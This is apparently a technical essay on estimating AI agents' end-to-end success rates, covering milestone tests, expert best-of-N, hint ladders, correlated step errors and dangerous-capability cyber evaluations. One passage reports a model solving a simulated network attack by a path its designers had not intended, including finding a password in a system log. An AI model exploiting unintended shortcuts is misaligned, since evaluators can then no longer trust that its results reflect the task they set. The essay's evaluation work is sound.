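Even with the right milestones, the estimate depends on where each test starts. In the agent-script task, the agent had to modify a simple program, run it, and then modify it again according to the output. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions to be poor. Starting the second milestone from these solutions gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a golden solution gave 4.3%. Both calculations used the same results for the first milestone, so the measured success rate on the second must have risen from about 1% to more than half.

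The measured end-to-end rate was 1%, based on a single success in 100 complete runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%. One choice of starting state gave an estimate of about a tenth of that rate and the other gave about four times that rate, so the starting state can change the estimate more than fortyfold. Both estimates fall within the confidence interval, so the experiment cannot show which was closer to the true rate.

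In principle, the agent's own states are the right ones to use, including the poor ones. If most runs that pass the first milestone leave messy code behind, then the second milestone really is hard for this agent. But seven states are a very small sample. Suppose one in seven of the states the agent reaches leads to certain success and the others to certain failure. The true conditional rate is then 14%, but there is a 34% chance that a sample of seven contains no good state. All 100 runs at the second milestone would then fail, and an interval calculated as if the runs were independent would exclude any rate above about 4%. More runs from the same seven states would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, so the evaluator needs more runs that pass the first milestone.

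Such errors would average out over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, because some samples would contain too many good states. Using a golden solution introduces an error that repetition does not remove. The solution can help or hinder the agent, and the researchers saw both effects in early experiments.

If no run passes a milestone, there are no successful states to sample, so the evaluator has to prepare a starting point. Højmark and colleagues used golden solutions in such cases. *Beyond End-to-End Success* includes a security task in which agents rarely reached the branch that the researchers wanted to compare, so complete runs provided little information about it. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) studies base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into usable agents and almost never complete a coding task from the beginning. Each test gives the base model a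 stronger model's successful run up to just before the decisive action, then checks whether any of several continuations solves the task. This can reveal differences between models that would all score zero on complete runs. Estimating an end-to-end success rate also requires an estimate of how often the base model would get that far alone.

An upper limit on a dangerous ability holds only if prepared states are no harder for the agent than the states it reaches in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this condition the "transport assumption". Clean starting states often make a task easier. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this with newer models in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They had agents write software for a seven-stage analysis of fruit fly behaviour, from tracking flies in video to comparing groups statistically.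 The agents attempted each stage separately and the whole analysis in one run, with three trials of each.

One stage of the analysis was to locate 21 points on each fly's body. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 mostly passed this stage as a separate task, but in the full analysis Claude Code passed it in one trial of three and Codex in none. Mistakes in earlier stages cannot explain the drop, because the researchers tested this stage without using the agents' earlier outputs. The agents put less work into the stage during the full analysis. Claude Code trained its models for less time, and Codex left out a technique for enlarging the training data that it had used in every separate trial. Tests that run only from one milestone to the next leave out the demands of managing a long task, so multiplying their success rates can overestimate an agent's chance of completing the whole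 task.

Mistakes from earlier stages contributed to Claude Code's failures at the final stage, the statistical comparison. It passed in all three trials of that stage alone but in none of the three full runs. When the researchers gave the code from the full runs correct outputs from every earlier stage, it passed in two of three. These numbers are rough, with three trials per condition, but evaluators can use the same method. By running an agent's code on both its own earlier outputs and correct ones, they can see how much of a failure came from earlier stages.

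Tests from golden states can also make an agent look worse than it is. Nie and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 table-processing tasks of 16 steps each. From golden states, it chose the reference action 82% of the time on steps 5 to 16, and it did not choose correctly at every step in any task. Raising 82% to the 12th power predicts a success rate of about 9% for those 12 steps alone. But in complete runs, the model finished 16 of the 20 tasks. It could retry in these runs because the software rejected wrong actions without damaging anything and the model had 32 attempts for its 16 steps. The tests from golden states allowed only one try at each step.

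Nie and colleagues also found that step accuracy can rank agents in the wrong order. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, they trained one set of models only on short tasks and another on tasks of mixed lengths. From reference states, the models trained on mixed lengths chose the reference action 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the models trained on short tasks. In complete runs of the same tasks, however, the models trained on mixed lengths succeeded in only 27 of 90, while those trained on short tasks succeeded in 46.

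## Estimating success from the help an agent needs

When an agent never passes some milestone, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N, a method that lets the agent continue with help from a human expert and then measures that help. Before each action, the evaluator samples N possible continuations from the model, removes duplicates, and sorts the rest by the probability the model gives to each. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats at the next message. The expert writes nothing, so every action comes from the model, though some may be actions it would rarely take alone.

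Choosing the continuation at position i in the list counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Each bit halves the estimated probability of success.

| Position chosen | Implied probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.1 |

The formula comes from information theory, in which it takes −log2(p) bits to pick out an item that has probability p. Phuong and colleagues assume that the expert will need the continuation at position i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to one, as probabilities must, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), and in the sum each subtracted term cancels the next added one:

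(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1

Weights of 1/2^i would also add up to one, but they fall much faster, so the 16th continuation would take 16 bits instead of 8.1.

For example, an agent might finish a task in four messages, with the expert choosing positions 1, 1, 3 and 2. These choices count as 1, 1, 3.585 and 2.585 bits, or 8.17 in total. The implied success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288, or about 0.35%.

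### Why bits do not convert to success rates

An expert-guided run takes useful actions more often than an ordinary run does, so the estimate has to correct for the expert's influence. The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each guided result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the agent would produce continuation x by itself and q(x) is the probability that the guided procedure would produce it. Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N instead uses a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), which depends only on the position i in the list.

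The difference is largest on easy steps. If almost every continuation makes progress, the expert's choice hardly matters and the weight should be close to 1. But the first position has a weight of only 1/2, so the method counts one bit of help even for a step the agent cannot fail. The table below shows the average weight for steps of different difficulty, assuming useful continuations appear in random order and the expert can read as far down the list as needed. If the weights were correct, the two columns would be equal.

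| Share of continuations that make progress | Average weight in expert best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% |

The method's estimate is nearly right for hard steps but only about half the true value for easy ones, and a long task may contain many easy steps. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of ten steps will finish the task 60% of the time, but the method would estimate about 0.07%. In practice the evaluator sorts the continuations by probability, which changes these figures somewhat, but no ordering can raise a weight above 1/2.

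Removing the penalty for the first position would double every weight. This would correct the estimate for steps an agent cannot fail, but make it too high for hard steps. A step on which 5% of continuations make progress would have an average weight of 8.9%, and four such steps in a row would make the estimate about ten times too high.

Højmark and colleagues go further and argue that no formula can turn bits into success rates. Their example lengthens an easy task with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each extra step adds one bit but leaves the success rate almost unchanged, so ten of them wrongly divide the estimate by 1,024. With enough extra steps, the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one, although the agent still completes it far more often. A formula that uses only the bit count would give both tasks the same success rate. Different weights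 would reduce the problem but not remove it, because if later positions have any weight, the first must have less than 1.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on the ten tasks they had used to test milestones, with three guided runs per task and 16 continuations at each message. Every estimate was lower than the measured success rate. The estimates averaged 3%, while the agents reached the correct final answer in 58% of ordinary runs.

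The estimate was much too low for the simplest task, in which the agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. When the expert takes the first continuation every time, eight messages count as eight bits of help, which gives an estimate of 1/256. On the hardest task, agent script, only 3% of ordinary runs ended with the correct answer, yet the estimate was 0.8%, higher than for the simplest task. Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured rates was about 0.06, so the method was almost useless even for ranking the tasks by difficulty.

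These estimates were too low, even though Højmark and colleagues left out guided runs that failed. Leaving those runs out should have raised the estimates, because a failed run implies a probability of zero, and so an infinite number of bits. The method is also laborious, since an expert may have to read 16 continuations for every message. Another expert might choose differently, and the method gives no confidence interval.

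### Counting the useful continuations

The same researchers proposed a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. The evaluator again samples N continuations at each message, but keeps the duplicates because they show how often the model produces an action. The expert counts how many of the N make progress, then picks the best one for the agent to carry out. The count divided by N estimates the success rate on that step. Multiplying these ratios over all steps gives an estimate of the success rate on the task, which an easy step now barely lowers.

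The calculation is Bayesian, as in the milestone method, but it assumes much less about each step at the start, using a Beta(1/50, 1/50) distribution. If s of ten continuations make progress, the mean estimate for the step is (s + 0.02)/10.04. When all ten make progress, this is 99.8%, compared with 91.7% under the milestone method's starting assumption. If that happens at each of eight steps, the estimated chance of succeeding at all eight is 98%, rather than the 50% that the milestone method's assumption would give.

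| Task | Measured, final answer | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | under 0.05% | 8% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 30% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% | 36% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 65% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 24% |
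| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 70% |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 98% |

The new estimates averaged 41%, and their rank correlation with the measured rates was about 0.77. They were still too low on eight of the ten tasks, in one case by 67 percentage points. They were off by 20 points on average, compared with 14 for the milestone estimates. But the milestone estimates used 100 attempts at each milestone. The Expert Completion Ratio used only three guided runs per task, and a guided run that failed counted as zero.

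The method makes two doubtful assumptions. One is that a continuation the expert marks as useless can never lead to success. If three of ten continuations make progress, the calculation counts the other seven as failed runs. Like p^n, it leaves out repairs, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that correct their own mistakes.

The method also assumes that all the useful continuations at a step leave the agent in an equally good position. Suppose five of ten continuations make progress at the first step, the expert picks the best, and one of ten makes progress at the second step. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. If the other four useful continuations would all have led to failure, the true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Since the expert always follows the most promising path, this error will usually make the estimate too high. The two errors affect the estimate in opposite directions, but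 they may not cancel out.

### Hints written in advance

An evaluator can save most of the expert's time by writing hints before the test and giving them to every agent in the same form. A hint ladder is a series of hints that each reveal more than the last. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes one with eight rungs for programming students. The first rung offers only encouragement, and the next five restate the problem, point to the relevant concept, ask a leading question about the next step, describe the approach in words, and work through a similar example. The last two give an outline of the code with key lines missing and then the full solution. The tutor uses the ladder to limit how much it gives away, but an evaluator can test an agent at each rung to see how much help it needs.

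Security researchers have used ladders like this for several years. CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known software flaws, has four levels of help. At level 0, the agent gets only the program's source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 the output from a crash, and level 3 the official fix. *CyberGym* (2025) found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded much more often at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1. No level is obviously the "unaided" one. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 because developers often start with the code and a bug report, and because the higher levels reveal parts of the solution.

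Guidance can also take the form of questions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from security competitions in which the goal is to find a secret string. In unguided runs, the agent got only the task. In guided runs, it answered a series of questions about intermediate steps, with one attempt at each, and the last question asked for the secret string. The questions could reveal information, as in one task where the second question asked which file contained a flaw and the third named the file.

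| Model | Unguided | Guided, final question | Share of all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

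Guidance raised the success rate of four models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Each model attempted each of the 40 tasks once, so a gap of 2.5 percentage points is one task, and chance could explain most of the differences. Besides the hints, guided agents had a different turn limit, with five turns for each question instead of 15 in all. The last column is a poor guide to complete success, since o1-preview answered the most questions but found the secret string less often than GPT-4o in guided runs.

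Those results are now out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview solved Cybench challenges on every attempt without guidance in Anthropic's tests. Hints can still make a difference on newer, harder benchmarks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on flaws in real web applications and on attacks that spread through simulated company networks, with three levels of information for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex scored 16.1% on the web tasks and 31.7% on the network tasks with the least information, and 33.0% and 46.3% with more concrete hints. Telling agents which pages of a web application contained flaws raised success by up to 21.8 percentage points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right place to look.

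Hints can also make success rates measurable when agents would otherwise score at or near zero. In *BountyBench* (2025), eight agents searched for flaws in real software. When they had no information about the flaw, the confidence intervals for six agents' success rates included zero. When they were told the type of weakness and the title of the original report, all eight had success rates clearly above zero.

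### From hinted success to unaided success

A success rate with a hint is a proper end-to-end rate for an agent that has that help, and for some purposes it is the figure an evaluator wants. A skilled person working with an agent might well supply the missing fact. To estimate how often the agent would succeed alone, however, the evaluator needs to know more. If the hint reveals one important fact, then

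P(success) = P(finds the fact) × P(success | fact) + P(does not find it) × P(success | no fact)

Runs with the hint measure only P(success | fact). Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs with the hint. Without the hint, it finds the fact in 5% of runs, and it succeeds by another route in 2% of the runs where it doesn't find the fact. Its unaided success rate is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.9%. An evaluator who knew only the 60% figure could not tell whether the unaided rate was nearly zero or nearly 60%.

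The hint in effect starts the agent from a prepared state, just after the milestone of finding the fact. The evaluator can also test that milestone by running the task without the hint and counting how often the agent finds the fact. If it never does, the evaluator is no closer to an estimate than before. As with any prepared state, the one created by the hint may not be realistic.

When the success rates with and without hints are both known, the formula can be rearranged to estimate how often the agent finds the hinted information itself. If GPT-5.5 could succeed on the web tasks only by first finding this information, its success rates of 16.1% without hints and 33.0% with them would mean that it found the information about half the time. This average gives more weight to tasks the agent is more likely to finish with hints, and the true figure would be lower if the agent could also succeed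 without finding that information. Evaluators would most want this estimate when unaided success is too rare to measure, but they can't calculate it then because it depends on the unaided rate.

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) simulates a job in which an agent has two working shifts and a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds to direct two workers in Cairo as they build desk lamps. The agent can be given a one-page hint covering where to buy parts, who can wire them, and the fact that phone stands make good lamp bases but are scarce. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without the hint and 9.2 with it. Three of the five trials with the hint produced at least nine lamps.

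An evaluator might define success as building nine lamps and try to estimate Sol's unaided success rate from the hinted trials. Ahmed and Khalil found that Sol did not discover the plan behind the hint in any of the five unhinted trials, so its discovery rate could still be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. Multiplying by the 60% success rate with the hint gives an unaided rate between zero and 27%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 60% or for other ways to build nine lamps. No unhinted trial reached nine lamps, so estimating the rate directly from those trials gives a similarly wide range.

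Other routes to success are a concern because strong agents do find them. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2-Codex was the first of its models to solve one simulated network attack, and that it used a path the designers had not intended. OpenAI then closed that path, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario. In another scenario, OpenAI expected GPT-5.3-Codex to recover a password by exploiting faulty encryption, but the model found the password in a system log. Giving the model a hint about the encryption would not have helped estimate how likely this was. After OpenAI removed the log, the model succeeded in the intended way.

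### What help scores can still show

The amount of help two agents need can show which is closer to completing a task when both would score zero alone, even though it doesn't convert into a success rate. OpenAI used hints this way in its August 2025 tests of GPT-5, which ran 30 trials of each of five simulated network attacks. The larger version, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the five unaided and two with a rough plan of the attack. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one unaided and four with the plan, so the gap between the models grew from one scenario to two. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because it worked at greater length.

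By December 2025, newer OpenAI models had solved all five scenarios at least once in 16 trials. Four of these were scenarios that gpt-5-thinking-mini had solved with hints, so success with a hint was a useful early sign. The fifth was one that neither GPT-5 model had solved even with a plan. Failure with help therefore doesn't mean that success without it is far off, since the next model may have the missing skill. Needing less help can also be a real advance. In a task that required analysing a compiled program, earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them.

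Comparisons between models are less reliable when the hint suits one of them better, because a hint removes particular obstacles and an agent with different obstacles gains less from it. In the lamp simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Sol without the hint, averaging 2.2 lamps per trial, but worse than Sol with it, averaging 4.6. Ahmed and Khalil had revised the hint around Sol's mistakes. Opus most often fell short because it bought too few stands, and the hint said that stands were scarce but not where to find more. The two models also ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap.

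More help doesn't always produce more success. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models longer and longer pieces of worked reasoning for the same problem. For 68% to 75% of problems, a model that succeeded with one length could fail with a longer one, because the extra reasoning sometimes distracted it. Some reversals would also occur by chance on problems that a model solves about half the time. The first level of help at which an agent succeeds may therefore reflect luck, so an evaluator needs several runs at each level to tell.

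The estimate also depends on whether success is measured by intermediate checks or by the final answer. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested hints on a task in which an agent had to choose advertising channels, and scored it on intermediate checks. The agent scored 0.31 with no hint, 0.62 when given the correct population data, and 0.85 when told which type of algorithm to use. In the run with the highest score, however, the agent went back to its own incorrect data and gave a wrong final answer.

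Bit counts are safest for comparing agents on the same task, with the same expert and about the same number of messages. The bit counts for individual steps may be more informative than the total. For example, an expert might take the first continuation at nine of ten messages and the fifteenth at the other, for a total of 17 bits. In another run, the expert might take the first continuation six times and the second four times, for a total of 16 bits. The totals are almost equal, but the agent in the first run has one serious obstacle, and removing it might let the agent finish the task regularly.

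## When step outcomes depend on one another

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the outcomes of two steps go together. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the agent always passes both steps or fails both. If the marginal rates are p1 and p2, the probability of passing both steps is

P(both) = p1p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is P(both) − p1p2 divided by the product of the two outcomes' standard deviations. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p is √(p(1 − p)).

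If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855 that both succeed. The product of the marginal rates, 0.81, is too low because the failures tend to occur in the same runs. In 100 runs, each step fails about ten times. If the failures are independent, about 19 runs contain at least one failure, but if ρ is 0.5, only 14 or 15 do. In the earlier example of an agent that cleaned and analysed data, each step succeeded half the time and both succeeded in 40% of runs, so the correlation was 0.6.

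The correlation can also be negative. An agent that uses most of its budget to get one step right has less left for the next, and the product of the marginal rates then overestimates the completion rate. If two steps each have a 90% success rate, the true completion rate can be as low as 80%, which happens when no run fails both.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring the reliability of long-running agents, reaches a different conclusion about positive correlation. It argues that if each step fails with probability ε, the chance of failing a task of T steps grows at least in proportion to ε × e^(ρT), which is exponentially worse than with independent steps. This cannot be right if ε stays the same. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, at most 10% of runs can contain a failure, however the failures are correlated. An agent can become much less reliable when errors cause more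 errors, but this also raises the marginal failure rate.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that with more than two steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the chance that every step succeeds. Suppose three steps each succeed half the time, the first two are independent, and the third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome. No two steps are correlated, but all three succeed 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% found by multiplying their success rates. If the third step instead succeeds exactly when the first two differ, the pairs are still uncorrelated, but the agent never passes all three. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the outcomes depend on one another.

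### Shared difficulty

One common reason step outcomes depend on one another is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent attempts many tasks of 20 steps each. It passes each step with probability 0.99 on half of the tasks and 0.80 on the other half, and the steps within any one task are independent. The agent completes 82% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. An evaluator who pools all the step results finds an average step success rate of 0.895 and forecasts a completion rate of 0.895^20, or 11%. In the pooled data, the correlation between two steps of the same task is only about 0.1, but over 20 steps it makes the actual completion rate almost four times the forecast.

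For tasks of n steps, averaging the step success rate p across tasks before raising it to the nth power can underestimate the overall success rate. The curve p^n bends upwards, so its average over several tasks is at least as high as the nth power of the average p. An evaluator can avoid this error by calculating p^n for each task and then averaging the results, which requires enough data on each task to estimate its p.

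Calculating each task separately may not be enough, because runs of the same task can differ too. An agent might choose a suitable software library in half its runs and an awkward one in the rest, making every later step easier or harder. The evaluator would then have to calculate separate success rates for the two choices.

Shared difficulty also makes an agent seem to improve during a task. In the example, the agent passes the first step 89.5% of the time. Of the runs that pass the first ten steps, 89% are on easy tasks, so the success rate on the eleventh step is 97%. The rate rises because most runs on hard tasks have already failed, not because the agent has improved.

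### Contamination

Step outcomes are also correlated when an early error makes later steps harder. The agent may build on a wrong file or repeat a mistake that is still visible in its history. Suppose an agent passes each step 95% of the time until its first error and 50% of the time afterwards. If the task has ten steps and a single error fails it, the success rate is 0.95^10, or 60%. The marginal success rate on the tenth step is 78%, because many runs already contain an error by then. Multiplying all ten marginal rates gives 22%, which is too low because those rates also count later errors in runs that have already failed.

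Tests from clean prepared states would give the right answer here. The agent would pass each step 95% of the time, and the product would be 60%. This method works only if the milestone checks catch every error. Suppose instead that 90% of runs pass the first milestone's check, but a third of those runs contain a flaw that the check misses. The agent passes the second milestone 90% of the time from a sound state and 40% of the time from a flawed one. An evaluator who starts the second test from a solution known to be correct will forecast 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In fact, 73% of the runs that pass the first check also pass the second, so the true success rate is 66%.

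Flaws of this kind were common in a study by Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. Their agents filled in grids, such as weekly plans, by looking up the right value for each square and saving it. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, but in 393 of those (37%) the grid contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as set. A check that looked only for this confirmation would have passed those 393 runs.

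The researchers also tested agents whose history looked clean while the error remained. They stopped 319 runs after a wrong value had gone into the grid, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. With the original history, 50% of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares were correct by the end. When the researchers edited the history to show the right value being saved, but left the wrong one in the grid, the figure fell to 44%. With a truthful note about the error, it was 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Most of the runs used up their 24 steps, so allowing more steps might have changed these differences. Still, an evaluator who sets up a starting state by cleaning up the agent's transcript should make sure that the files and databases match it.

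Contamination is hard to identify from ordinary runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have caused the later trouble, or the file may have been hard to edit. Difficulty shared between steps can produce such a gap on its own. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the agent passes the second step 91% of the time after passing the first and 81% of the time after failing it, even though errors in that example don't affect later steps.

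An early error may even help if the agent learns from it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within the same task and found that agents recovered from 57% of the later errors overall, but from 76% of those that were the same type as the earlier error. This difference may instead arise because some types of error are easier to recover from.

### How far the product of marginal rates can be wrong

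Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the error from multiplying marginal rates. Call a run clean at step k if it has passed every earlier step, and write R(k−1) for the probability of this. Let ρk be the correlation between being clean and passing step k. The conditional success rate qk then differs from the marginal rate pk by

qk − pk = ρk × √(pk(1 − pk)) × √((1 − R(k−1)) / R(k−1))

Their Proposition 2 shows that the product of the marginal rates differs from the true success rate by at most the sum of the absolute values of these gaps, from the second step to the last. In the two-step example with rates of 90% and a correlation of 0.5, the gap is 0.05. The agent therefore passes the second step 95% of the time after passing the first, and its success rate on both steps is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, as before.

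The last factor in the formula grows as clean runs become rarer. If pk is 0.9 and ρk is 0.1, the gap is 3 percentage points when half of the runs are still clean and 9 points when only a tenth are. A weak correlation that hardly matters early in a task can therefore cause large errors in the estimates for later steps. If all the correlations are positive, all the gaps have the same sign and the product is too low.

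The limit is often much larger than the actual error. In the ten-step contamination example, the product is 38 percentage points too low, while the limit is 89 points. Lin and colleagues calculate that for 20 steps at 90% each, correlations of about 0.13 push the limit past 100 points, which makes it uninformative. An evaluator also needs R(k−1) to calculate the gap at step k, and anyone who has measured R(k−1) for the last step already knows most of the success rate. The result is more useful for explaining why a product was wrong than for correcting a forecast of rare success.

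### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated tasks

A forecaster might also ask the agent how confident it is at each step and multiply the answers to estimate its chance of completing the task. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of success, so that steps given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample that calibrated confidence on steps need not give calibrated confidence on the task. Suppose one flip of a fair coin decides both steps of a two-step task. An agent that states 50% confidence at each step is calibrated, and the product is 25%. But the true success rate is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

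The problem depends on what counts as passing a step. If a step passes only when the task can still succeed afterwards, then the first step never passes in the second case, and 50% confidence that it will pass is no longer calibrated. But an evaluator who could tell whether the task can still succeed would already have solved most of the forecasting problem.

Overconfidence on single steps can matter far more than dependence between them. Lin and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as a success if all four answers were right. When the model answered chains of maths questions in one conversation, multiplying its stated confidence in each answer predicted an average success rate of 84%, but the actual rate was 42%. Multiplying its measured success rates on the individual questions gave 37%. Dependence raised the actual rate about 5 points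 above the 37% expected from independent steps, while overconfidence raised the prediction 47 points above it.

### Measured correlations

The four-question chains also gave direct estimates of the correlation between step errors. For maths questions in one conversation, the average correlation between pairs of errors was 0.089, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.159. It was close to zero for maths questions in separate conversations, and for trivia questions in either arrangement. One positive result in four, with an interval that barely excludes zero, is weak evidence that step errors are correlated. The questions were also unrelated, so an error on one had little chance of causing an error on another.

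Lin and colleagues then measured dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with up to 50 actions per run. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B made 416, across 134 games. A planning program supplied with the game calculated how many actions remained from each state, so the researchers could grade every action in three ways. The table gives the correlation between passing a step and having passed all earlier steps, calculated within each game so that differences in difficulty between games do not affect it.

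| What counts as passing a step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not moving further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Taking an action the game allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| Moving closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All of these correlations are positive, although the confidence interval for the smallest includes zero. Under the most lenient definition, Llama passed about 96% of steps, which left few failures to compare. Changing the definition changed the correlation more than tenfold for both models, so a correlation is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know which definition was used.

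Pooling the games raised Qwen's correlation under the lenient definition from 0.035 to 0.079, which suggests that shared difficulty added to any contamination. Even these small correlations had a large effect over many steps. Over 20 steps, the product of Qwen's marginal rates was 49%, but the measured rate of passing them all was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the measured rate was 27%. These are rates of making no backward move, and an agent can make one and still finish the chore.

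### Errors placed in the context

The most direct way to test for contamination is to insert errors deliberately. Sinha and colleagues did this in their running-total task by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

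Even with an entirely correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than on the first turn, because the conversation was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

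Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. Like smaller models, they became less accurate when it contained errors. A test that started them from a prepared, error-free state would therefore have shown almost no weakness, however often they failed after their own mistakes.

By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, and asking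 models to recheck their previous answers gave mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this method suits a running total better than a task that depends on details from much earlier.

To see whether the effect mattered outside this task, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. The estimates are rough because nobody reran the tasks without the early errors.

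Reasoning does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Contextual Drag*) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
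|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points. The researchers had chosen problems that weaker open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so harder problems might affect the strongest models more. Telling a model that the earlier solution was wrong did not restore its accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts were more similar to the wrong solution than attempts made without it.

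In the running-total task, a model can ignore its old answers and do the next sum. But the models in the maths experiment had to look at a failed attempt at the same problem, which is closer to what an agent does when it retries a step. A reasoning agent might therefore do well after an error elsewhere in the task but badly when it retries the step it failed.

Where an error appears in the conversation may also matter. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models rarely corrected a false claim in their own reasoning, but were much more likely to correct it when the same words appeared to come from a user or a tool. If an evaluator starts an agent from a prepared state and presents the earlier work as someone else's, the agent may be more willing to question that work than it would be to question its own.

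### Does failure compound faster than a constant rate predicts?

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that long runs fail faster than a constant hazard rate would predict. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far, and p^n assumes it is the same at every step. They suggest the cause may be agents' limited ability to notice and undo an early error.

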